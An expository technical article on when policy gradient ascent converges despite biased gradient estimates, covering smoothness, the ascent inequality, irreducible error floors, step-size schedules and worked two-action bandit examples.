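# Convergence of policy gradient ascent when the gradient estimates are biased

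## Policy gradients, their estimates and what convergence means

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards instead of worked examples. The program chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that depends on a vector θ of adjustable numbers (usually the weights of a neural network). The algorithm runs the policy, records the actions and the rewards that follow, and uses this record to estimate a direction in which moving θ would increase the expected reward. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process. Engineers train robot controllers, game players and language models this way.

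Policy gradient ascent follows an estimate of the true gradient. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a finite sample, and in most implementations it is also biased, meaning that its average over infinitely many samples would still differ from the true gradient. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a "folklore guarantee" that these methods converge to a stationary point, a parameter value where the true gradient is zero, if the objective is smooth enough and the gradient estimates are exact or unbiased. Most implementations don't meet the second condition. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on the size of the bias and on what "converge" means, which varies between papers.

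### The decision process and its objective

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution ρ over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a bounded reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. With finitely many actions, a common choice is the softmax, which makes π_θ(a|s) proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}). For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, a common choice is a Gaussian whose mean depends on θ.

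Running the policy produces a trajectory τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …), with probability

p_θ(τ) = ρ(s_0) · Π_t π_θ(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

The discounted return of a trajectory τ is R(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t), and the objective is the expected return, J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, and |J(θ)| is at most r_max/(1−γ).

J is generally not concave. If it were, every stationary point would be a global maximum and much of the theory would be easy. Agarwal and colleagues give a counterexample in which the policy earns a reward r only by choosing correctly in two successive states, so J is r times the product of the probabilities of choosing correctly in each state. One softmax parameter vector makes both probabilities 3/4, and J = 9r/16. The opposite vector makes both 1/4, and J = r/16. Halfway between the two vectors,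 both probabilities are 1/2, and J = 4r/16. If J were concave, its value at the midpoint would be at least the average of its values at the ends, 5r/16.

### From the objective to an estimate

Differentiating J directly gives ∇J(θ) = ∫ R(τ) ∇p_θ(τ) dτ. This integral is not an expectation under the policy, so running the policy does not let anyone estimate it. The remedy is the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns it into one:

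∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ].

The logarithm turns the product in p_θ(τ) into a sum, and neither ρ nor P depends on θ, so their terms vanish on differentiation. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) · Σ_k ∇log π_θ(a_k|s_k) ].

The vector ∇log π_θ(a|s) is the score function. Because the algorithm can compute this vector from the policy alone, it only needs to act in the environment and see the rewards, without knowing how the environment works.

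Replace the expectation by an average over m sampled trajectories, each cut off after H steps, and the result is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

g = (1/m) Σ_i [ Σ_{t<H} γ^t r_t^i ] · [ Σ_{k<H} ∇log π_θ(a_k^i|s_k^i) ].

Multiplying out the brackets pairs every reward with every score, including the scores of actions that came after the reward. Those later pairs contribute nothing on average. Given the past, the mean score is Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇log π_θ(a|s) = ∇Σ_a π_θ(a|s) = ∇1 = 0. They do contribute noise. Dropping them gives the GPOMDP estimator of Baxter and Bartlett (2001), which *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2019) presents as a refinement of REINFORCE:

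g = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_{t<H} γ^t r_t^i · Σ_{k≤t} ∇log π_θ(a_k^i|s_k^i).

By the same zero-mean identity, the algorithm can subtract a baseline from the return without changing the estimator's expected value. A baseline is any quantity that does not depend on the action.

Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021) point out in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient* that both formulas give unbiased estimates of the gradient of the return over the first H steps, but that the cut-off makes them slightly biased estimates of the gradient of J. Stopping each trajectory at a suitable random time removes this bias. Theorists still study this version; for example, *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) analyses GPOMDP with geometrically distributed trajectory lengths.

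### Bias and noise on a two-action bandit

Every estimator splits into three parts,

g_t = ∇J(θ_t) + b_t + n_t,

where the bias b_t is the estimator's expected value minus the true gradient, and the noise n_t is what is left over, with mean zero given θ_t. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms*, begin their analysis from the same split. For the size of the noise, the usual measure is the one in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), the expected squared length E‖n‖², which that paper calls the variance of the vector. Averaging m independent trajectories divides it by m. It does nothing to the bias.

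A bandit, which is a decision process with a single state and a single decision, provides an example. One action gives reward 1 and the other gives 0, and the policy picks the first action with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1+e^{−θ}). Then J = p and the true gradient is p(1−p). The score is 1−p for the first action and −p for the other, so REINFORCE returns 1−p with probability p, and 0 otherwise. This estimate has mean p(1−p), so b = 0, and variance p(1−p)³.

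The true gradient is 0.09 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, but the standard deviation of one estimate rises from 0.03 at p = 0.9 to 0.27 at p = 0.1. The latter is three times the gradient because the estimate is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. Subtracting a baseline c from the reward changes the variance to p(1−p)(1−p−c)² without changing the mean, but it can increase the variance. At p = 0.9, subtracting the average reward p, a common choice, raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0576.

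If a faulty judge awards the losing action 0.2 instead of 0, the expected estimate becomes 0.8·p(1−p), so the bias is b = −0.2·p(1−p). Ascent slows by a fifth but still moves towards the better action from every θ, because this bias shrinks along with the gradient. If a fault instead shifts every estimate by −0.09 at every θ, the expected step is p(1−p) − 0.09, which is positive only for p between 0.1 and 0.9. Ascent that starts in this range stalls around p = 0.9, where the true gradient is still 0.09. Ascent that starts below p = 0.1 tends to drift towards the worse action, and taking more samples per step only makes that drift more reliable.

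### Smoothness and step size

A gradient describes J only near θ, and a proof needs to know how far the description holds. Smoothness supplies this. J is L-smooth if

‖∇J(θ′) − ∇J(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖ for all θ and θ′,

and it follows that J(θ′) differs from the linear prediction J(θ) + ⟨∇J(θ), θ′−θ⟩ by at most (L/2)‖θ′−θ‖². On the bandit the second derivative is p(1−p)(1−2p), whose largest absolute value is about 0.096, and that number is L. (The second derivative is positive for p below 1/2, so even this one-parameter J is not concave.)

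The update is θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η g_t, and L limits the step size η. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), which studies a method for training language models, notes that 1/L is a standard choice when gradients are exact. For noisy gradients, *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) requires steps below 2/L. In some theorems η is constant, and in others it shrinks over time under the Robbins–Monro conditions, Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞. The first condition allows the shrinking steps to move θ any distance, and the second keeps the accumulated effect of the noise finite.

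### What papers prove when they prove convergence

For a general policy class, the goal is to reach a stationary point, or an approximate one where ‖∇J(θ)‖ is small. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) calls this "the best we can hope" for when the objective is highly non-concave. On the bandit, the gradient is the same at p = 0.001 and p = 0.999, so its size alone does not distinguish a nearly worst policy from a nearly best one. Saddle points and plateaus cause the same difficulty in larger problems.

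The commonest theorem bounds the smallest expected squared gradient over a run. In Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, the bound, restated for ascent with unbiased estimates, noise variance at most c and steps of at most 1/L, is

min_{t≤T} E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ [ 2(J* − J(θ_0)) + cL Σ_t η_t² ] / Σ_t η_t,

where J* is the supremum of J and the sums run from 0 to T. Steps of 1/(L√(t+1)) bring the right side down at the rate log T/√T. The proof in fact bounds a weighted average over the run, and the minimum cannot exceed the average. With a constant step the average does not go to zero. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, show for policy gradients that it settles into a neighbourhood of zero whose size is proportional to η.

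Convergence rates in this literature look more varied than they are because ε is defined differently across papers. Zhang and colleagues require a squared gradient of at most ε, which takes on the order of ε⁻² steps. Yuan and colleagues require a squared gradient of order ε², which takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, up to logarithms. Replacing ε with ε² in the first rate gives the second, if we ignore batch sizes and trajectory lengths.

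A bound on the minimum gradient norm doesn't identify the iterate that attains it. Ghadimi and Lan observe that picking the best iterate is difficult because the gradient norms aren't known exactly. The bound also doesn't guarantee a small gradient at the last iterate, which is often the one people keep. For example, a run of 10,000 steps with an average squared gradient norm of 0.01 could have a squared norm of 1 at each of the final 100 steps.

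Ghadimi and Lan get round this by outputting an iterate chosen at random, with probability proportional to 2η_t − Lη_t² (uniformly, if the step is constant). The expected squared gradient at this iterate is exactly the weighted average that the proof bounds. The guarantee still holds only on average over runs and over the random choice of iterate. By Markov's inequality, the squared gradient in a single run exceeds ten times the bound with probability at most one in ten. For more confidence, they run the method several times and estimate the gradient at each candidate output, but this check depends on unbiased estimates. With a biased estimator it measures the length of ∇J + b, and on the bandit with the constant shift, p = 0.9 would appear exactly stationary.

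Almost sure convergence results describe what individual runs do in the limit, with probability 1. Under Robbins–Monro steps and unbiased estimates, Weissmann proves that the objective value converges and that the lower limit of ‖∇J(θ_t)‖ is zero. The proof shows that Σ η_t‖∇J(θ_t)‖² is finite. Since Σ η_t is infinite, the gradient norm cannot stay above any positive level forever, but it could still rise above that level infinitely often. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2025) stresses that convergence of the objective value does not by itself imply that the gradient converges to zero, then proves by a separate argument that the gradient does converge to zero. For policy gradients, Zhang and colleagues prove almost sure convergence to the set of stationary points, using trajectories of random length to keep the estimates unbiased. These results apply to the last iterate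 in the limit, but they don't bound how long convergence takes, and they require step sizes that shrink to zero.

None of the statements so far excludes a saddle, a stationary point from which J rises in some directions and falls in others. Approximate second-order stationarity adds a condition on curvature. Mu and Klabjan call θ an ε-second-order stationary point if

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λ_max(∇²J(θ)) ≤ √(χε),

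where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and χ bounds how fast that matrix changes. They prove that biased policy gradient ascent reaches such a point with probability 1−δ in about ε⁻⁶·⁵ iterations, up to logarithms. The bias has to be no larger than the order of the step size, and at every saddle the noise must have a component in the directions along which J curves upward. Adding artificial noise secures the second requirement. The first is a real restriction on the estimator.

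Even with ε = 0, a point that meets the definition may not be a local maximum, because the curvature may be zero in a direction in which J keeps rising. Theorists rule out this case by assuming that every saddle has a direction of strictly positive curvature. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent with vanishing steps avoids these strict saddles with probability 1. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier policy gradient papers claimed convergence to "locally optimal" policies from any starting point, when the theory supported this only for runs that begin near a local optimum.

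The user of a policy cares about its return, and it is easy to confuse convergence of the return with convergence to the optimal return J*. When J(θ_t) converges, as in Weissmann's theorem, it settles at some value, possibly a poor one. Convergence to J* is a much stronger claim and needs an extra property, gradient domination, under which a small gradient implies a small gap J* − J(θ). Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of this property for policies with a separate probability for each state and action, given a starting distribution that covers the states an optimal policy visits. They conclude that with exact gradients, the best policy found in T rounds is within ε of optimal once T is large enough. This guarantee also concerns the best iterate, not the last. But returns, unlike gradient norms, are easy to estimate from the trajectories the algorithm has already collected for its gradient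 estimates, though finding the best policy still means evaluating on the order of T policies.

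## The ascent inequality and the error floor

The standard convergence proof bounds from below how much a single step raises the return on average, then adds up these bounds over a run. Weissmann's theorem follows from this argument when the estimates are unbiased. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) includes bias in the argument, and its result contains a term, called the error floor, that neither more steps nor smaller steps can reduce.

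The argument needs a limit on each part of the error. Ajalloeian and Stich assume that at every θ

E‖n‖² ≤ M‖∇J + b‖² + σ²,

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ², with 0 ≤ m < 1.

The constant σ² covers noise that remains even where the expected estimate is zero, and M lets the variance grow with the expected estimate. The constant m measures relative bias, which disappears along with the gradient, and ζ² measures additive bias, which does not. In the earlier two-action bandit, the faulty judge's bias of b = −0.2∇J gives m = 0.04 and ζ = 0, while the constant shift of −0.09 gives m = 0 and ζ = 0.09. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) obtains a bound of the same three-term shape under weaker conditions.

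### One step

Smoothness limits how far J can fall below its linear prediction. For the step from θ_t to θ_t + ηg_t, this means

J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ J(θ_t) + η⟨∇J, g_t⟩ − (η²L/2)‖g_t‖²,

where ∇J is short for ∇J(θ_t). Now insert g_t = ∇J + b_t + n_t and take the expectation given θ_t. The noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the inner product and leaves ⟨∇J, ∇J + b_t⟩. It does not drop out of the squared length:

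E‖g_t‖² = ‖∇J + b_t‖² + E‖n_t‖² ≤ (M+1)‖∇J + b_t‖² + σ².

Together these give

E J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ J(θ_t) + η⟨∇J, ∇J + b_t⟩ − (η²L/2)(M+1)‖∇J + b_t‖² − (η²L/2)σ².

This is where the step size needs a limit. If η ≤ 1/((M+1)L), then the factor (η²L/2)(M+1) is at most η/2. The inner product also contains the squared length of ∇J + b_t, as the identity

⟨∇J, ∇J + b_t⟩ = ½(‖∇J‖² + ‖∇J + b_t‖² − ‖b_t‖²)

makes plain. (To check it, write b_t as the difference of ∇J + b_t and ∇J, and expand its squared length.) After substitution, the two terms in ‖∇J + b_t‖² cancel:

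E J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ J(θ_t) + (η/2)(‖∇J‖² − ‖b_t‖²) − (η²L/2)σ².

The last move is to replace ‖b_t‖² by its upper limit, which produces the ascent inequality:

E J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ J(θ_t) + (η/2)(1−m)‖∇J‖² − (η/2)ζ² − (η²L/2)σ².

So a step raises the expected return wherever ‖∇J‖² is larger than (ζ² + ηLσ²)/(1−m). Where ‖∇J‖² is smaller, the expected return may fall.

The inequality depends on the length of the bias but not its direction, which is a worst-case simplification. For very small steps, the expected gain is close to η(‖∇J‖² + ⟨∇J, b_t⟩), so a bias that points along the gradient speeds up ascent and one that points against it slows ascent down. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2019) makes this observation about policy gradients that use a biased critic, meaning a learned estimate of future reward. However, the inequality it gives in support is too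 strong. It assumes a concave J and includes the inner product ⟨∇J, b⟩ in the gain at every step size up to 1/L, but this term cancels at exactly 1/L. For example, if J = −θ²/2, then L = 1, and for one noiseless step of size 1 from θ = −1 with b = 0.1, the paper's lower bound on the new return is 0.095, although J is never above zero.

### The whole run

Taking full expectations and summing the ascent inequality over T steps makes the intermediate returns cancel. What remains on the left is the total expected rise, which cannot exceed the initial return gap F = J* − J(θ_0). Rearranged, the sum reads

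(η/2)(1−m) Σ_t E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ F + (ηT/2)ζ² + (η²LT/2)σ².

Dividing by ηT(1−m)/2 gives the bound of Ajalloeian and Stich:

(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2F/(ηT(1−m)) + ηLσ²/(1−m) + ζ²/(1−m).

Nothing here needs J to be concave. The proof uses only its smoothness and the fact that it has a finite supremum.

With L = F = σ² = 1, M = m = 0, ζ = 0.1, a step size of η = 0.01 and T = 20,000 steps, each of the three terms in the bound equals 0.01. The term left over from the starting point is 2/(0.01 × 20,000), the noise term is 0.01 × 1 × 1, and the bias term is 0.1². The average squared gradient is therefore at most 0.03, so a typical gradient length is at most about 0.17.

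Running forever at this step size removes the first term and leaves a bound of 0.02. Cutting the step size to 0.001 without running longer makes the bound worse. The noise term drops to 0.001, but the first term grows to 0.1 because ascent has too little time to make progress. Under this bound, the best constant step size is η = √(2F/(LTσ²)), which minimizes the sum of the first two terms and makes them equal. This gives 0.01 for 20,000 steps and 0.001 for 2,000,000 steps. In the longer run, each of the two terms is 0.001 and the bound is 0.012. Taking a hundred times as many steps reduces the first two terms by 90%, but the bias term is still 0.01.

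For a fixed ηT, smaller steps reduce the total loss from noise but not from bias, because the noise term in the ascent inequality is proportional to η² and the bias term to η. Suppose the step size is divided by ten and the number of steps is multiplied by ten. At a given gradient, each step's guaranteed gain and loss from bias are a tenth as large, but there are ten times as many steps, so both totals are unchanged. Each step's loss from noise is a hundredth as large, so the total falls tenfold. Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel over ten small steps, while ten copies of the same bias add up to the same error as in one large step. Larger batches also reduce only the noise term.

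Relative bias behaves quite differently from additive bias. If ζ = 0 there is no floor, and a suitable choice of step and run length brings the bound as close to zero as anyone wants. The cost is time, since m enters only through the factor 1/(1−m). Ajalloeian and Stich illustrate this with top-k compression, which saves communication between machines by keeping only the k largest of the gradient's d coordinates and setting the rest to zero. With exact gradients this has m of at most 1 − k/d and no additive bias. Keeping 1% of the coordinates could therefore multiply the bound by 100. When they trained an image classifier this way, it reached about the same training error as with the full gradient, only more slowly. (They used momentum, which their theorem does not cover, so the experiment supports the theory only loosely.)

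They also looked for the floor directly on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem with a step size of 0.01, adding a constant of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient and noise with variance 0 or 1. The small bias affected where the iterates settled only when there was no noise, while the large bias dominated the noise. Comparing ζ² with ηLσ² predicts this pattern. When a noisy run levels off, the plateau alone therefore doesn't show which of the two terms is responsible. Lowering the step size is a simple test, because it lowers a plateau caused by noise but not one caused by bias.

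### Trading bias against variance

Engineers often accept some bias in exchange for less variance, and they usually judge the tradeoff by the mean squared error, ‖b‖² + E‖n‖². The bound suggests judging it by the error floor instead. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, uses the same kind of bound and writes its floor as the squared bias plus ηL times the variance. Its method mixes two gradient estimators with a weight α and adjusts α to make this floor small. The paper notes that this amounts to minimising the mean squared error when ηL is close to 1.

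With smaller steps, the two criteria can rank estimators very differently. Suppose one estimator has no bias and a variance of 1, and another has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1. The biased estimator is five times better by mean squared error, at 0.2 against 1. But at ηL = 0.01, the unbiased estimator contributes 0.01 to the bound and the biased one contributes 0.101, so the unbiased estimator is about ten times better. Smaller steps justify accepting more variance to remove a given amount of bias. This holds for long runs, where the first term of the bound is small. In a short run that term dominates, so the choice of estimator matters less.

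The floor also puts a limit on how long a run is worth paying for. To bring the bound down to ε + ζ²/(1−m), Ajalloeian and Stich need a number of steps of order

LF · [ (M+1)/(ε(1−m)) + σ²/(ε²(1−m)²) ],

and there is little point in choosing ε much below the floor. In the worked example, their constants give 80,000 steps of size 0.005 for a bound of 0.02, twice the floor. Halving the bias to ζ = 0.05 lowers the floor to 0.0025, but reaching twice the new floor takes 16 times as many steps, about 1.3 million. An engineer who improves an estimator and keeps the old training budget may see little of the benefit.

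For additive bias, no algorithm of the same general type can do this much faster. Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, prove a lower bound on the number of gradient estimates that matches the upper bound up to constant factors. It applies to algorithms that never move along a coordinate in which every estimate so far has been zero, including plain gradient ascent from θ = 0. In the objective they use to prove the bound, the gradient in each coordinate stays at zero until the previous coordinate has moved far enough, so the algorithm has to discover the coordinates one at a time. Each discovery is slow because, with noise, an estimate reveals the next coordinate only with a small probability.

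### The floor is tight

Without further assumptions, no sharper proof can lower the bias term. Ajalloeian and Stich demonstrate this with an estimator that uses up the whole allowance for bias. Fix a vector v of length ζ and let

g = ∇J + ρv, where ρ² = 1 + (m/ζ²)‖∇J‖².

There is no noise, and the squared bias is ρ²ζ² = ζ² + m‖∇J‖², exactly the permitted maximum. Ascent comes to rest where g = 0, that is, where ∇J = −ρv. At such a point ‖∇J‖² = ζ² + m‖∇J‖², and solving for the gradient gives

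‖∇J‖² = ζ²/(1−m).

A run that starts where the bias cancels the true gradient never moves, and its average squared gradient equals the floor. The simplest case is J = −θ²/2 with a constant bias of 0.1. The update is θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η(0.1 − θ_t), which converges to θ = 0.1 for any step size between 0 and 2. The true gradient there is −0.1, and its square is 0.01, the same as the bias term in the worked example. The bandit with the constant shift also reaches its floor, since ascent stalls at p = 0.9 with a gradient of 0.09.

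One might hope that a cleverer update rule would escape, perhaps with momentum or adaptive steps. A short argument rules this out for additive bias. Consider two objectives,

J₁(θ) = −½‖θ‖² + ⟨v, θ⟩ and J₂(θ) = −½‖θ‖² − ⟨v, θ⟩, with ‖v‖ = ζ.

An estimator that always returns −θ has a bias of length ζ for both objectives. An algorithm that receives only these estimates behaves identically for both. But the two true gradients differ by 2v at every θ, so at any point the algorithm outputs, at least one of them has length ζ or more, which is at or above the floor. The algorithm can do better only with information from outside the estimator, such as direct measurements of the return.

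Tightness concerns only the worst estimator that satisfies the assumptions, so a particular estimator may do better. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of Gaussian smoothing, which estimates a gradient from two function values as [J(θ+τu) − J(θ)]/τ · u, where u is a random Gaussian vector and τ is a small number. In one setting, their general theorem leaves an error of order d times larger than an earlier analysis by Nesterov and Spokoiny, where d is the number of parameters. The earlier analysis uses the fact that this estimator is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a slightly blurred version of J, so knowing the source of a bias can give a much tighter bound than knowing only its size.

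### A small gradient bound with no convergence

The bound concerns the gradient alone, and it is compatible with iterates that run off to infinity. Ajalloeian and Stich show this with the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. With its sign reversed for ascent, it is

J(θ) = −½θ² − ½ for |θ| ≤ 1, and J(θ) = −|θ| otherwise.

This objective is well behaved, since it is concave and smooth with L = 1, and its only stationary point is the maximum at θ = 0. Suppose the gradient estimate is ∇J + 2. For θ above 1, the true gradient is −1, so the estimate is +1 and every step moves θ further from the maximum. Starting from θ_0 > 1, the iterates are θ_t = θ_0 + ηt, and the return falls without limit. This happens at every step size, though smaller steps slow the decline.

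The theorem holds only trivially here, because every point on the line is already below the error floor. The additive bias has ζ² = 4, while the true squared gradient never exceeds 1. Ascent diverges in this example whenever the bias exceeds the steepest slope, which is 1. With a bias of 0.9 instead of 2, it would settle at θ = 0.9. Even a small bias can cause divergence if the objective is nearly flat far from its maximum.

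Discounted returns are bounded, so J cannot fall to minus infinity, but the parameters can still diverge. On the bandit with the constant shift, noiseless ascent that starts below p = 0.1 sends θ to minus infinity and the return to zero, while the true gradient stays under 0.09. Ajalloeian and Stich leave open whether modified updates or stronger assumptions on the bias could prevent such divergence.

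### Steps that shrink

With a constant step, the noise term never reaches zero. The classical remedy is to shrink the step size under the Robbins–Monro conditions, Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞. These come from *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which studies a different problem. An experimenter sets a level x, such as a dose, observes a noisy response y whose mean increases with x, and wants to find the level at which the mean response equals a target α. Robbins and Monro use the rule x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(α − y_n) and prove that the expected squared distance to the right level goes to zero. They require Σ a_n² to be finite, along with a second condition that implies Σ a_n = ∞, and give a_n = 1/n as an example. Steps of 1/n² would fail, because they add up to less than 1.65 and x might never reach its target. The proof relies on a monotone response with a single solution,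 so only the step-size conditions carry over to a non-concave J.

The ascent inequality works just as well with a different step at each t. Let the additive bias vary too, so that ‖b_t‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ_t², and write S_T for the sum of the first T step sizes. Summing as before gives

(1/S_T) Σ_t η_t E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ [2F + Lσ² Σ_t η_t²]/((1−m)S_T) + [Σ_t η_t ζ_t²]/((1−m)S_T).

Under the Robbins–Monro conditions, the first bracket stays bounded while S_T tends to infinity, so the contributions of the starting gap and the noise both vanish. The last term is a weighted average of the squared biases, divided by 1−m. If the additive bias ζ_t is a constant ζ, this term equals ζ²/(1−m) for every T, so shrinking the steps does not reduce it.

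Relative bias leaves no error floor in the limit. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), allow the expected estimate to differ from the gradient as long as its component along the gradient is at least a fixed fraction of the gradient's length and its own length is at most a fixed multiple of the gradient's. They show that the weighted average of squared gradient norms converges to zero under Robbins–Monro steps. If J is also twice differentiable and its squared gradient norm has Lipschitz derivatives, the expected squared gradient norm at the last iterate also converges to zero.

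Convergence to these limits can be very slow. In the worked example, step sizes of 1/(t+1) add up to only 10.5 after 20,000 iterations, compared with 200 for a constant step size of 0.01. The bound is then about 0.36 with the decaying step size and 0.03 with the constant one. A slower decay, such as 1/√(t+1), does better over finite runs. It narrowly violates the second Robbins–Monro condition, but the weighted average still converges because Σ η_t² grows much more slowly than Σ η_t.

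### Bias that fades

If ζ_t goes to zero, however slowly, then so does its weighted average, and the floor disappears from the bound on the average gradient. Individual runs that stay bounded do not need a minimum speed either. For a sufficiently smooth J, Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, show that the gradient goes to zero on such runs, with probability 1, whenever the bias does. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, do not assume that the run stays bounded, but they require the error to shrink in proportion to the step:

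‖b_t‖ ≤ η_t(q + p‖∇J(θ_t)‖) for some positive constants p and q.

The bias moves θ by at most η_t‖b_t‖ at step t, which is of order η_t² when the gradient stays bounded. These displacements have a finite sum, so the bias can move θ only a limited distance over an infinite run. On the bandit, if the shift of −0.09 is divided by t+1 and the step size is 1/(t+1), the bias moves θ by a total of 0.15 over an infinite run. If the shift stayed constant, the total would be infinite.

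Restated for ascent, their conclusion is that either J(θ_t) goes to infinity, or J(θ_t) converges to a finite value and ∇J(θ_t) goes to zero. A discounted return with bounded rewards cannot go to infinity, so only the second case is possible for policy gradients. They prove this for deterministic errors. In a separate theorem, they prove that the same conclusion holds with probability 1 for zero-mean noise, whose variance may grow with the squared gradient.

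Weissmann's theorem and many earlier results left open whether the gradient norm keeps rising again after it has come close to zero. The proof that it stops doing so is by contradiction. Suppose the norm falls below ε/2 infinitely often and also exceeds ε infinitely often. By smoothness, θ must move at least ε/(2L) during each climb from ε/2 to ε, so the step sizes during a climb add up to at least some fixed amount. The gradient norm stays above about ε/4 throughout, so once the errors have become negligible, J rises by at least a fixed amount during each climb. Infinitely many climbs would push J to infinity, which contradicts its convergence.

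Errors proportional to the step size arise naturally in the incremental gradient method, which is the case Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis have in mind. This method cycles through the parts of an objective and updates the parameters after each part. The later gradients in a cycle are therefore computed at a point that has already moved by a distance proportional to the step size, and because the objective is smooth, the resulting error is of the same order. The lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list such errors as a standard case, alongside bounded errors and zero-mean noise.

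Some policy gradient biases can be shrunk toward zero by adjusting a parameter. When the algorithm cuts trajectories off after H steps, the bias shrinks like γ^H, apart from a factor that grows slowly with H. To keep the bias proportional to step sizes of 1/t, H only has to grow like the logarithm of t. With γ = 0.99, reducing γ^H to one millionth takes about 1,375 steps per trajectory.

Reducing τ can also make the gradient estimates noisier. The bias of Gaussian smoothing is at most proportional to τ, so setting τ_t proportional to η_t would satisfy the condition. This works if J can be evaluated exactly, but in reinforcement learning the algorithm observes only noisy returns, and dividing their difference by τ multiplies the noise variance by 1/τ². With τ_t = η_t, the noise contributes η_t²/τ_t² = 1 at every step, and the sum diverges. τ can shrink more slowly, because for bounded J the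 ascent inequality requires only that Σ η_t ζ_t² and the accumulated noise Σ η_t² σ_t² be finite. Steps of 1/t with τ_t = t^(−1/4) make both sums finite. The bias then fades far more slowly than Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis require, but the gradient still comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

### Bias that does not fade

When the additive bias persists, shrinking steps eliminate the noise and leave θ to follow the biased direction ∇J + b. Tadić and Doucet work out where this ends. Let β be the largest bias that keeps recurring in the limit. They consider runs that stay in a bounded region and objectives that are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes J around every point. For such runs they prove, with probability 1, that

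limsup ‖∇J(θ_t)‖ ≤ C√β,

where the constant C depends on J and on the region. In the limit, the return also stays within a distance proportional to β of the set of returns that J takes at its stationary points. They show that the policy gradient algorithm they study meets the smoothness requirement.

The averaged bound gives a typical gradient of order β, which is much smaller than √β when β is small. Tadić and Doucet's rate is weaker, but it holds for every late iterate of almost every bounded run, including the last one, which an averaged bound cannot guarantee. Their result does not imply that the return converges. With a persistent bias, θ may circulate indefinitely, because b, and hence the biased direction, need not be the gradient of any function. For an objective with only p derivatives and d parameters, the exponent of β in their guarantee is (p−d)/(2(p−1)), which is close to zero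 unless p is well above d. For a neural network with millions of parameters, only the version for analytic objectives gives a meaningful bound.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the iterates stay bounded, as the Huber example would suggest. Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, give conditions under which it holds. They require input-to-state stability, a notion from control theory. For the continuous-time version of the algorithm, this means that the influence of the starting point dies out and the remaining distance from the target is at most some increasing function of the size of the bias. The iterates then end up in a neighbourhood of the target, which is small if the bias is small. To prove that the iterates stay bounded in the first place, they also require the expected update to be Lipschitz and a suitable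 energy function to grow quadratically. Their analysis assumes a single target that attracts θ from everywhere, which a non-concave return seldom has.

If boundedness is in doubt, one suggested remedy is to project each iterate back onto a bounded set. This keeps θ finite, but the bias can still lead ascent to a poor policy. On the bandit with the constant shift, if θ is confined to the interval from −5 to 5, noiseless ascent that starts with p below 0.1 stops at θ = −5, where the policy picks the better action less than 1% of the time.

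## Conditions on bias and variance, and how they are related

Ajalloeian and Stich's limits on noise and bias are one choice among many. Demidovich and colleagues compare eight sets of conditions from earlier papers and complain that new papers keep adding their own without relating them to the old ones. These relations matter because a convergence theorem proved under a weak condition also covers every estimator that meets a stronger one, while a lower bound proved under a strong condition also holds under any weaker one. Shyam and Bullins proved their lower bounds for estimators whose bias and variance stay below fixed constants, so no weaker condition can give the same algorithms a faster guarantee.

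### How fast the noise may grow

For unbiased estimators, the simplest condition is bounded variance, E‖g − ∇J‖² ≤ σ², which Ghadimi and Lan assume. This condition excludes noise that grows with the gradient. For example, an estimator that returns 2∇J or 0 with equal probability is unbiased, but its variance is ‖∇J‖².

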